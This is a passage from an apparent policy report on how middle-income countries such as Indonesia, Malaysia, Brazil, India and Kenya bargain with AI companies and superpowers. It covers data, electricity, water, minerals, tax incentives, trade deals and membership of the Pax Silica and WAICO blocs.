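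A clause on market entry matters more for bargaining. Neither country may require an American company to hand over technology or source code, or to use a particular technology, as a condition of doing business. This would prevent Indonesia from offering OpenAI access to its users in exchange for a promise to use Indonesian chips or share its methods with an Indonesian university. The clause does not apply to government procurement, so a ministry could still ask for these things when it buys AI for itself.

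Indonesia's trade deal with the United States has caused the most argument over personal data. In July 2025 the White House announced that Indonesia would recognise the United States as having adequate data protection under Indonesian law (Antara News, the state news agency). That would make it easier for American companies to move Indonesians' personal data to the United States. Critics think this may violate the constitution and the country's data protection law (The Jakarta Post, *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement*, 2026). Press associations also fear that the deal will undermine a regulation on what digital platforms owe news publishers (Karyza, *Press sounds alarm over US trade deal's threat to publisher rights*, 2026). Malaysia has likewise agreed not to make American platforms pay into a domestic fund (USTR, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement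 on Reciprocal Trade*). A compulsory royalty like the one India proposed could meet similar objections in both countries.

Neither country has received much in return yet. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed the legal basis for the tariffs set in the deals. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared his country's agreement "null and void", but appeared to retreat the next day, according to *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, published by Fulcrum, a site run by a research institute in Singapore. Fulcrum noted that the digital clauses did not depend on the emergency powers and may survive.

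By December Johari was using the agreement to argue for lower tariffs. Malaysian goods already faced a 10% tariff over forced labour, and the United States was considering another 18% over excess production capacity. The total of 28% would exceed the 19% maximum that Johari says the agreement guarantees, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). But the agreement also lets either side impose extra tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices, so the United States kept the right to raise tariffs even though Malaysia's promises on data and taxes would limit its policies for years.

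Indonesia was still hoping to complete its deal in 2026. In October, *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (Antara News, 2026) described the agreement as "proposed". The same week, parliament passed a national data law that also regulates transfers abroad (Faisol, 2026, *RUU Satu Data Indonesia Disahkan, Atur Transfer Data ke Luar Negeri*). Depending on how the government applies it, the law could strengthen Indonesia's position in the final talks or give the United States a new complaint.

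The United States used a different tool against Brazil in July 2025, when its trade representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The section allows tariffs in response to foreign policies that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and harm American commerce. The complaints covered Brazil's rules for social media platforms, its limits on sending personal data abroad and Pix, the popular payment system run by its central bank. The investigation does not oblige Brazil to change anything, but it lets Washington threaten tariffs if Brazil keeps those rules.

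A compulsory training royalty could lead India into another trade dispute with the United States, since most of the companies paying it would be American. India's 2% levy on foreign online sellers led to one in 2021, when the US Trade Representative found the levy discriminatory and prepared tariffs, but suspended them. India ended that levy in 2024 and abolished a separate 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington.

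### Scattered data and small languages

Even without these limits, many governments have less to sell than they think. Useful records are spread across ministries, in incompatible formats or on paper, and much of the economy leaves no official records. An AI company that wanted Indonesian health records might have to spend years cleaning them, and would pay less as a result. Language data may also be worth less than governments expect, because many poorer countries have dozens or hundreds of languages, and the market for a model in any one of them may be too small to justify the cost.

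The usual reply is that governments can pool their data. Indonesia's new law follows an older policy, One Data, that asks agencies to use common standards and share their data. Countries can also work together on shared languages such as Tamil, which has speakers in India, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Singapore. The Latin American partners in Latam-GPT did this for Spanish and Portuguese.

Pooling data makes it more useful, but others can still find substitutes. It probably helps local developers and public services more than it strengthens a government's bargaining position with OpenAI. It also creates a bigger target for attackers. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on one Indonesian national data centre disrupted more than 200 public bodies, many of which had no backups.

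### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has shown how a small language community can keep control of its data. In 2018 it ran a competition that asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences. In ten days about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build software that transcribes Māori.

Around that time, Lionbridge, an American company that collected language data for technology firms, was offering up to $45 an hour for Māori recordings. At that price, the whole collection would have earned less than $14,000. Te Hiku refused to sell and wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and decides on each request for access. Users must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers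 consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori people.

The licence has let Te Hiku turn the recordings into its own products, which are worth far more than the recordings would have sold for. But most of the money came from the New Zealand government, which awarded Te Hiku's language technology project NZ$13 million over seven years. Te Hiku also trains its models with Nvidia's software and chips, so it depends on the same supplier as most national AI programmes.

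A licence also cannot prevent companies from collecting similar data elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, and reported that its training data included more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori. OpenAI had gathered the audio from the internet and needed no permission from Te Hiku. A government could use the same kind of licence for its own collections, but it would work best for recordings that nobody has put online.

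### Are citizens' records the state's to sell?

Unlike Te Hiku's speakers, most patients, defendants and taxpayers did not choose to contribute their data. A government that sells their records is trading information they gave it for another purpose. They also bear the risk if the buyer loses the data or uses it to refuse them insurance.

Hanif Abdul Halim (2025) made a similar case against Indonesia's deal in The Jakarta Post, arguing that any agreement to send citizens' data abroad needs reciprocity, enforceable protections and democratic accountability. Indonesia would find it hard to secure enforceable protections because the United States has no general federal privacy law. Rianto, in *Between Trade and Trust*, a policy brief from an economic research institute in Jakarta, recommends that Indonesia seek a reciprocal and enforceable framework that covers the whole United States.

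A government can answer part of this objection by keeping the records under its own control, as Finland does, and by asking for consent or letting people opt out. It could also spend the income on the services that produced the data, such as hospitals. Consent rules and opt-outs would reduce the number of records on offer, and some buyers would go elsewhere.

India has tried selling records without such safeguards. Its transport ministry gave 87 private companies access to its databases of vehicle registrations and driving licences, and by July 2019 had earned ₹65 crore, about $7.5 million. The following year, the ministry scrapped its policy of selling the data in bulk because of concerns about privacy and misuse.

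## Do electricity, land and minerals give host countries leverage?

AI companies need a country's land and electricity to build a data centre there, whereas they can collect its text from the internet without permission. Both land and electricity have become scarce, which ought to help governments that have them to spare. Malaysia has started to raise its charges and reject projects, and investors have kept coming. Brazil and India are still cutting taxes to attract them.

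### What a year is worth

The power needed to train the largest models is doubling every year, according to Chatham House. Developers can build a data centre in about two years, but a new power station or transmission line often takes longer, and there are long waiting lists for gas turbines and large transformers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) cites an estimate by the property consultancy JLL that 57% of data centre projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, partly because of residents' objections and partly because of grid connections and equipment.

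A year's delay costs a company much more than a year's electricity. At $5 per GPU-hour, the 100-megawatt data centre described earlier would make about $350 million a year in profit and spend $59 million on electricity. Opening a year earlier is therefore worth nearly six years of free electricity, and far more at $10 per GPU-hour. A host that can provide a grid connection now has more to offer than one that can provide cheap power in three years.

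In the bargaining formula, waiting a year for the next-best site lowers the value of the company's outside option by up to $350 million. An even split would give the host half of that, or up to $175 million.

Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly become the main constraint on AI by 2030, even for the United States. It says that, of all the ingredients of a national AI programme, energy "may give middle powers the highest potential leverage". This applies best to countries with their own energy. Much of South-East Asia relies on imported gas, and turmoil in the Middle East has squeezed its supply, according to The Star's *Southeast Asia's data boom faces energy squeeze* (2026). The Gulf states have the fuel but now have to insure against missile attacks. Brazil is better placed, since it gets nearly 90% of its electricity from renewable sources and its wind and solar farms often have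 to switch off because the grid cannot take their output.

### Three kinds of tax break

Brazil's government created its scheme, Redata, by decree in 2025, but the decree lapsed without a vote in Congress. Congress then passed a new bill, which President Lula signed in September 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*.

| | Brazil | India | Malaysia |
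|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Five years without import duty and some other federal taxes on equipment | No tax until 31 March 2047 on a foreign cloud company's income from customers abroad | A tax allowance worth 60% or 100% of capital spending, or a tax rate of 10% or 15% (new companies) |
| What it must do | Use only renewable or low-emission power, offer 10% of capacity to the home market and invest 2% of the equipment's value in Brazil | Use approved Indian data centres and serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller | Meet conditions on spending, local staff, local suppliers and green technology |
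| Status in December 2026 | Law 15.504, in force | Finance Act 2026, in force | Open to applications until the end of 2027 |

The Indian terms come from KPMG (2026) and the Malaysian ones from AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). (AMRO is an economic research office that serves the South-East Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea.)

To compare the cost of these schemes, suppose the same 100-megawatt data centre opened in each country, with the same electricity bill and wages. Suppose also that

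- corporate tax is 25% in India, 24% in Malaysia and 34% in Brazil,
- an owner that books most of its profit abroad leaves its local company a profit of 15% on costs of $850 million a year, the margin that India's new rules accept,
- an owner that books its profit locally makes $1.55 billion a year, as it would at $10 per GPU-hour, and
- Malaysia grants the full 100% allowance, and Brazil's suspended taxes would have added 10% to the price of $3.7 billion of equipment.

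The next table shows what each host keeps from electricity, wages and tax over four years, roughly the life of the first set of chips. The Brazilian figures with Redata also include the compulsory 2% investment of $74 million.

| Host | Profit booked abroad: no tax break | With tax break | Profit booked locally: no tax break | With tax break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $370 million | $370 million | $1,800 million | $370 million |
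| Malaysia | $370 million | $250 million | $1,730 million | $680 million |
| Brazil | $790 million | $490 million | $2,720 million | $2,430 million |

India loses $1.4 billion if it could have taxed the company's profit, and nothing if the company would have moved that profit abroad anyway. Nobody knows which would have happened. GDN Online's *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres* reports that lawyers told Reuters foreign companies had worried about a future Indian tax on their global income. India has therefore given up a threat that companies took seriously for 21 years. If the Indian company supplies only the building and power while the foreign company owns the chips, India will collect less than the table shows. Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala (2026) say in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the new law leaves several questions unresolved.

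Brazil gives up about $300 million in either case, nearly all of it when the equipment arrives, and keeps its right to tax profits later. That is the better deal for a country whose tax authority can make companies report their profit locally. The government expects Redata to cost R$5.2 billion in 2026 and about R$1 billion in each of the next two years, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The cost probably falls because a wider reform abolishes two of the suspended taxes in 2027.

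The Brazilian law could still be disputed. Shortly before the final vote, senators changed its rules on imported equipment and energy sources. They classified the changes as edits to wording, which let the bill skip a second vote in the lower house, although the Senate's president reported doubts about one of them (Queiroz 2026, *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas*).

### Malaysia raises its price

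Malaysia drew investors with cheap electricity, plentiful water and its position next to Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Johor, across the border, received $35 billion of the investment that Singapore turned away. Johor had almost no data centre capacity in 2020 but about 80% of Malaysia's total in 2024.

By December 2024 developers had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts, equal to about 40% of all the generating capacity in Peninsular Malaysia. Governments have tightened the terms several times since the middle of 2024:

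- Johor rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, and a year later stopped approving the two types of data centre that use the most water.
- From January 2026 the federal government began to decide exemptions from import duty and sales tax on data centre equipment case by case, according to MDEC's *Policy Update on Import Duty and Sales Tax Exemptions* (2026).
- In February 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country had stopped approving new data centres unrelated to AI, according to WaterTech Online's *Malaysia to restrict data center permits* (2026).
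- By November Johor had approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for data centres, against applications for 73 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026).
- New projects now pay a connection charge of RM89.64 per kilowatt, up from RM8.50, and must get at least 30% of their energy from renewable sources, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New data centre projects subject to higher load connection charge* (2026).

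Water is the tightest constraint. AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of data centres use 4.2 million litres a day, so 21 million litres a day would cool about 500 of Johor's planned 7,000 megawatts. Most new sites will therefore need treated wastewater, which the Chinese operator ZDATA says it already uses, or closed cooling systems like the one Japan's NTT is installing.

The higher connection charge comes to RM9 million, or about $2.2 million, for a 100-megawatt data centre. If companies pay it every month, as Malaysian businesses do for some other per-kilowatt charges, it would be $26 million a year, still less than 8% of the profit at $5 per GPU-hour. At Malaysia's special water tariff, the same data centre would pay about $2 million a year for water.

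None of this has driven investors away so far. A government task force set up in February 2025 has approved 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion, or about $55 billion, according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). These projects may not be built, and all 27 were approved before the latest charge. But developers are asking for more than three times as much water as the state will give them, so they would probably pay more for it.

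Malaysia could find out how much more by auctioning grid connections, as governments do with radio spectrum. A price of 1% of the capital cost would raise $44 million from a 100-megawatt site. An auction would also discourage speculative applications, which surely make up some of the total because a developer can apply in several places and build in one.

### When hosts bid against each other

Scarcity helps a host only if companies compete for its sites more than hosts compete for companies. When a company makes several places bid, the winner can keep at most the difference in value between its site and the runner-up's. If Johor can connect a data centre a year before Thailand can, it can ask for up to $350 million more than Thailand without losing the company. Johor loses that advantage if Thailand catches up, even if power is scarce everywhere else.

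Thailand may be catching up. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that the firm was getting more enquiries about Thailand, where developers are building larger campuses, but he still considered Johor one of the most stable places to build.

States within one country can also bid against each other. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A minister in neighbouring Karnataka, who had a reason to exaggerate, said that Andhra Pradesh had offered ₹22,000 crore (about $2.5 billion) in concessions, including discounts on land and water. If he was right, and the hub reaches its planned gigawatt, the concessions come to about $250 million per 100 megawatts, or four years of the electricity and wage payments in the example. The electricity payments are not all gain, because generating the power costs money.

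US export controls can also change what a site is worth, because land with a grid connection is worth little to an AI company that cannot get chips for it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule, which will take effect once it appears in the Federal Register, also requires licences for data centres that rent significant computing capacity to Chinese companies. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the Malaysian projects most at risk are those that depend on Chinese demand.

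### What hosts have won

Some hosts have nevertheless written useful conditions into their laws and permits.

**Computing capacity.** In the 100-megawatt example, Redata's 10% clause would put 10 megawatts on the Brazilian market, enough for about 3,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The company can sell this capacity at its normal price, so Brazilian firms would benefit mainly from access rather than lower prices. It can also offer the capacity to public bodies and research institutions, or avoid the requirement by spending another 10% of the equipment's value on research and development in Brazil. That would cost $370 million, so most companies will presumably prefer to sell the capacity.

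**Local suppliers.** Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems. Ng Sze Han, the state's investment minister, says data centres have historically "delivered limited spillover to the local economy". AMRO estimates that only around 30% of the value added in construction stays in Malaysia. The share is about 70% for operating expenses, but these are mainly rent and utilities and exclude replacement chips and the owner's profit. If it comes into force, Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States would forbid rules that force American companies to use particular technologies, which may make Selangor's requirement hard to defend.

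Redata requires companies to cover all their demand with renewable or low-emission electricity. Malaysia has let companies buy renewable power directly from independent producers since September 2024, and the government has suggested that data centres generate their own electricity, according to The Star's *Power shift* (2026). Rules like these protect households better if the power comes from new plants, because a company that buys power from an existing dam or solar farm leaves less for everyone else.

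Amazon and a Malaysian government agency run a programme to prepare students for technology jobs, and Johor trains data centre technicians. The benefits of this training are limited because a typical data centre has only 30 to 50 permanent jobs, according to AMRO, and many skilled Malaysians leave for Singapore.

### Kenya's stalled data centre

A country with land and energy can still fail to get its data centre. In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington, President William Ruto of Kenya announced that Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42 would build a $1 billion data centre about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power from Olkaria and eventually grow to 1 gigawatt.

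Two years later the project had stalled. Ruto blamed a shortage of power, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Kenya's peak demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts, and the finished site would have needed more than 40% of that amount. But Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that talks broke down because Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to pay for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft asked.

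The power shortage and the payment guarantee may be holding up different stages. The shortage rules out a gigawatt soon, but the first phase reportedly needed about a tenth of that, so the payment guarantee looks like the reason nothing has started. John Tanui, a senior official, said the plans had "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country*. Microsoft may still build something smaller.

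The guarantee would have moved the risk of idle machines from two rich companies to a heavily indebted government. Kenya's clean power was valuable, but Microsoft could ask for the guarantee because it had many other places to build and few Kenyan customers were waiting for the capacity.

### Indonesia's nickel

Indonesia has gone further than any data centre host in forcing foreign companies to invest. A 2009 mining law gave mining companies five years to start processing their ore in the country. The government banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, loosened the ban in 2017 for companies that were building smelters, and imposed it in full from January 2020.

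Indonesia had only a handful of nickel smelters before it banned exports of nickel ore, and more than 40 by 2024. According to the government, exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. Indonesia now mines about 60% of the world's nickel and refines more than 40%.

But foreign companies own most of the plants. The American research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about 75% of Indonesia's refining capacity. Many smelters also received long tax holidays. The Indonesian economist Faisal Basri argued in 2023 that about 90% of the benefit went to China, but Joko Widodo, then president, rejected that figure. Even if Basri overstated China's share, the $30 billion of exports overstates what Indonesia earns, because it includes the owners' profits and the cost of imported machinery and materials.

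The government has since claimed a larger share by raising royalties on nickel ore in 2025 from 10% to between 14% and 19%, depending on the price. This is Vernon's obsolescing bargain, which works better with smelters than it would with data centres because smelters last for decades and cannot move away from the ore.

In 2019 the European Union, whose steelmakers use nickel, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Indonesia's ban on ore exports. In November 2022 a panel ruled that both the ban and the requirement to process ore domestically broke the rule against export restrictions in GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods. It rejected Indonesia's argument that the measures prevented a critical shortage. Indonesia appealed the next month, but the WTO's appeals body has no judges because the United States has blocked new appointments. The ruling therefore has no legal force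 yet, and the ban remains.

In July 2025 Indonesia also agreed to remove restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States as part of the two countries' proposed trade deal. Indonesian ministers said this applied only to processed minerals.

The ban worked because few other countries could replace Indonesian ore and because Chinese steel companies had the money and technology to build smelters quickly. Nickel ore is also mostly waste, so it makes sense to process it near the mine. A similar ban on bauxite, or aluminium ore, did much worse after it began in June 2023. China could buy plenty of bauxite from Guinea and Australia, and most of the planned Indonesian refineries had made little progress.

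### Do AI companies need these minerals?

Nickel gives Indonesia very little leverage over AI companies. About two-thirds of nickel goes into stainless steel and much of the rest into batteries and alloys. Data centres use some in pipes, backup batteries and the gas turbines that power them, but the companies that make these would pay a higher price rather than stop production.

Copper matters more, since a data centre contains about 27 tonnes per megawatt by a common industry estimate. A 100-megawatt site would therefore need 2,700 tonnes. At $10,000 a tonne, that is $27 million, or 0.6% of the $4.4 billion capital cost, so AI companies would hardly notice if the price doubled. A complete cut-off would stop construction, but no single country could impose one, because many countries mine copper. Indonesia's tin is used closer to the chips, because about half of the world's tin becomes solder,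 the metal that joins electronic parts to circuit boards. But buyers could turn to China, Peru and other producers.

Rare earths are the best example of minerals that can give a country bargaining power. They are 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets, hard drives and the polishing of chip wafers. China refines about 90% of the main ones. In October 2025 it announced export controls that covered foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of advanced chips. Within a month it agreed to suspend them for a year in a truce in which the United States also made concessions.

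Brazil has the second-largest rare-earth reserves after China, more than a fifth of the world total, but mines less than 1% of world output. Its only large producer, Serra Verde in the state of Goiás, opened in 2024 and sold its early output to China because almost nobody else could separate the metals. In early 2026 the US government's development bank agreed to lend the company $565 million. A Brazilian export ban today would therefore harm one mine and hardly affect chipmakers.

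Brazil could instead require buyers to build separation plants in the country, as Indonesia did with smelters. It would have willing partners, since the United States, Europe and Japan all want a supply that China does not control. The main customers would be governments and magnet makers, so Brazil would be more likely to win lower tariffs or investment in processing than better terms from OpenAI or Microsoft.

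So far Brazil has preferred to offer tax incentives for critical minerals. *Lei Complementar nº 235, de 27 de agosto de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) exempts tax benefits under the national critical minerals policy from new limits on tax breaks.

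## Is it better to join a bloc, hedge between blocs or pool resources?

A government with little bargaining power of its own can look for partners. The United States and China have each set up an AI grouping that middle-income countries can join. Members have so far given up very little by joining and received very little in return. Buying from both sides gives a government more choice, but Washington has made it risky to buy Chinese chips. Sharing computing capacity with neighbours could save the most money, but few countries outside Europe do it.

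### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes it as a framework for cooperation on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026 and India in February, and by August it had 25 signatories. Thirty-five countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on wider access to AI, and after a summit in June that figure was mistakenly circulated as Pax Silica's membership.

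The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Signatories pay no dues, have no votes and gain no right to buy chips. Any money comes through separate projects. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the initiative, announced $50 million for PaxPass, an application meant to speed up shipments of goods for the AI industry. That is equivalent to $2 million for each of the 25 signatories. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) also lists a training school with Stanford University and a planned "economic security zone" in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

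### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's grouping, WAICO, is a formal international organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Eight more followed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in a Xinhua report of 9 November.

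Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. Its main terms are these:

- **Scope:** civilian AI only.
- **Benefits:** a platform to match members that need AI products with members that supply them, help with training and research, and joint work on open-source AI. The agreement allots no member a fixed amount of money or computing time.
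- **Dues:** annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses for its members, with possible adjustments for a country's level of development. Companies, individuals and other governments can also give money if WAICO's Council approves.
- **Decisions:** by consensus, or by two-thirds of the members present and voting if consensus fails. Two-thirds of all members must attend.
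- **Leaving:** at least a year's notice.

With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could carry a decision. But the agreement comes into force after only three ratifications, and with three members any two could make every decision. China ratified first, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Magliveras worries that if few others follow, WAICO will amount to a bilateral arrangement.

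Members have taken on few obligations. According to a Chinese summary published by the business news outlet Yicai, membership will not affect cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. President Xi Jinping has also said that China will fund 5,000 AI research projects and training programmes, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. He made that pledge in a speech, so members have no claim to the funding under the agreement.

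WAICO could matter more later. Its functions include aligning members' technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding rules without a new treaty. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. Countries with few engineers seem most likely to do so, because they would get equipment, training and standards from the same source. For now, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance "more aspirational than impactful".

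### Who has joined what

The table covers the main countries compared so far. The Pax Silica column is based on publicly reported signatures, and the WAICO column on SESEC's list of the first 37 signatories.

| Country | Pax Silica Declaration | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|
| India | February 2026 | Not on the list |
| Brazil | None reported | 16 July 2026 |
| Indonesia | None reported | 16 July 2026 |
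| Malaysia | None reported | 16 July 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| South Africa | None reported | 16 July 2026 |
| Kenya | None reported | 16 July 2026 |
| Chile | June 2026 | Not on the list |
| UAE | January 2026 | Not on the list |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Not on the list |
| Saudi Arabia | None reported | Not on the list |

Only Kazakhstan appears in both columns. Helberg announced on 25 June that it would sign the Declaration that week, and three weeks later its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). Kazakhstan has good reason to stay on good terms with Russia, China and the United States, because it borders the first two and its national supercomputer runs on American chips.

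In *WAICO emerges*, Hárs (2026) suggests that Kenya and Ethiopia had "little choice" in picking a side because they owe China for large infrastructure projects. Debt may have played a part, but Kenya was still hoping that Microsoft and G42 would build its geothermal data centre, so it may simply have wanted a second option. Brazil looks similar. It has been talking to China about cloud computing, chips and critical minerals (Forum Macao, *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation*, 2026), while an American government bank finances its main rare-earth mine.

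WAICO's appeal in South-East Asia seems to be practical. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that an Asian diplomat told Reuters China had been "making inroads" in the region by helping countries build AI skills.

### India's argument about joining

India has stayed out of WAICO, which Hárs attributes partly to Pakistan's membership. Pax Silica caused more argument. The United States left India out of the launch, and Jairam Ramesh, a senior politician in the opposition Congress party, said India would have benefited from being in the group.

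The case for India joining Pax Silica depended partly on a misunderstanding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Indian media presented it as a semiconductor alliance, but the State Department had always described it as more about AI than chips. A country hoping to attract chip factories was therefore joining something broader and vaguer. Other commentators called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If so, India is safer inside, but it would also be helping to enforce chokepoints that Washington controls while its own factories still depend on Chinese electronic parts and rare-earth magnets. Opponents also object that India has traditionally avoided joining either side's blocs.

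Both sides probably expected too much. India could already import advanced chips without a licence, so joining brought no benefit there. Membership also did not exempt India when the United States barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June, four months after it joined, though it did give Indian officials a meeting in Washington at which to complain. India remains in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include China, so it has given up little freedom.

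American chip rules have not followed membership for other countries either. The UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica in the same month, but the July 2026 rule that eased chip exports covers only the UAE. The licence requirement that Washington announced in November applies to Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which signed the WAICO agreement. It also applies to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and to Thailand, which is not on SESEC's list. American officials seem to care more about whether chips or computing time could reach Chinese companies than about which bloc a country has joined.

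### Specialising and aligning

Chatham House describes four approaches for middle powers: specialise, align, share or hedge.

Specialising means dominating one part of the supply chain. Chatham House's model is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. This gives the Dutch leverage, but they have had trouble using it independently. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China, following American pressure. The machines' light sources come from San Diego, which gives the US its own legal control over them. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica.

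Among middle-income countries, Malaysia comes closest, with about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing. But foreign companies such as Intel and Infineon own many of the plants and could move work elsewhere. Chatham House advises governments to back only one or two niches and to block foreign takeovers of important firms. It regards Britain's failure to keep DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, as a major strategic loss. Blocking takeovers would not give Malaysia control of plants that foreign companies built.

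A country that aligns commits itself to one superpower's technology in return for better access. Chatham House cites the UAE, calling it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", and warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. G42 may soon be an example, since it still faces an April 2027 deadline to become an American company despite all its concessions. Chatham House advises aligned countries to get written terms on when the other side may suspend access. The UAE could not get such terms for G42, even with $1.4 trillion to offer. A country with less to offer would presumably get weaker terms, although it would also have fewer ambitions for Washington to worry about.

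### Hedging between suppliers

Chatham House cites Japan and Singapore as examples of hedging, as both buy American chips and cloud services while funding models in their own languages. Both are founding members of Pax Silica, so they hedge mainly among suppliers that Washington accepts. Singapore has gone somewhat further by building some of its SEA-LION models on Alibaba's Qwen.

Adding Chinese chips is much riskier. On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law. It reasoned that Huawei had probably made them with American technology without the necessary licence. The warning could affect any company that uses the chips and does business with the United States. Malaysia's short-lived plan for a national system built on Ascend chips came six days after the warning.

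The bargaining formula used earlier, G = ½(V + g − f), shows when hedging is worthwhile. Suppose Chinese chips raise the value of the government's own option, g, from 10 to 20. That adds 5 to what it gets from an American supplier. If Washington responds by restricting chip sales, and the value of an American deal, V, falls from 100 to 85, the government loses 7.5, which leaves it 2.5 worse off than if it had not bought the Chinese chips.

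Hedging with Chinese models costs far less, because a government can run downloaded copies on American chips it already owns. If the United States sanctions a Chinese developer, the government can switch to an American or European open-weight model, provided it has kept one ready.

The government also needs staff who can make the switch. Chatham House recommends reserving money, agreeing on an alternative partner in advance and requiring suppliers' systems to work together. It also warns that a government can become locked in without noticing, as its data formats, training and software come to depend on one vendor. Brazil's Serpro, which already works with several vendors, is better prepared than most.

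### How sharing a machine works

Europe has gone furthest in pooling. LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, cost about €200 million. The European Union paid half, Finland a quarter, and ten other countries the rest. The EU's half of the computing time goes to researchers across Europe, and the contributing countries divide the other half in proportion to what they paid. A small country such as Estonia can therefore use a machine it could not have afforded alone, and nobody has to negotiate over each project.

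Sharing a data centre saves the most money when members need a lot of computing for short periods. Suppose four countries each need 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for three months a year to train models. At the costs given earlier, a data centre with 1,000 chips costs about $126 million. Four separate ones would cost about $500 million and stand idle for nine months a year. If the countries took turns on one, each would pay about $31 million. The saving shrinks for chatbots and public services, which need chips every day, and it disappears if all the members need the data centre at the same time.

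Buying chips jointly gives governments less bargaining power than they might hope. Ten countries that each bought enough hardware for a 100-megawatt data centre might together pay Nvidia $20 billion, which is under 5% of its annual revenue at the current rate. Other customers would take the chips if the group walked away. The same order would matter much more to AMD, whose chips power the LUMI supercomputer. Joint buying should work better for software, since serving an extra user costs a model developer much less than making an extra chip costs Nvidia. A group could also insist on contract terms that a small ministry would not get alone, such as the right to move its data to another supplier.

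Countries can also build models together, as the Latin American partners in Latam-GPT did. Brookings, the Washington think tank, has argued for a narrower joint effort in industrial AI, meaning AI for factories and other heavy industry. This is attractive because manufacturers hold machine data that American AI companies cannot collect from the internet, and a model that predicts when a machine will fail can be far smaller than a chatbot.

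Germany has tried something similar within its own car industry. Since 2021 it has spent more than €100 million of public money on Catena-X, a network through which BMW, Volkswagen and their suppliers exchange data. So far they have used it mainly to trace parts and calculate carbon footprints. Those uses are valuable, but they suggest that competing companies share data most readily when a regulator or customer already wants it. To pool data between countries, several governments would have to persuade companies that compete across borders. Malaysia's electronics plants and Indonesia's nickel smelters have valuable data, but foreign owners control much of it.

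### What the regions have paid for

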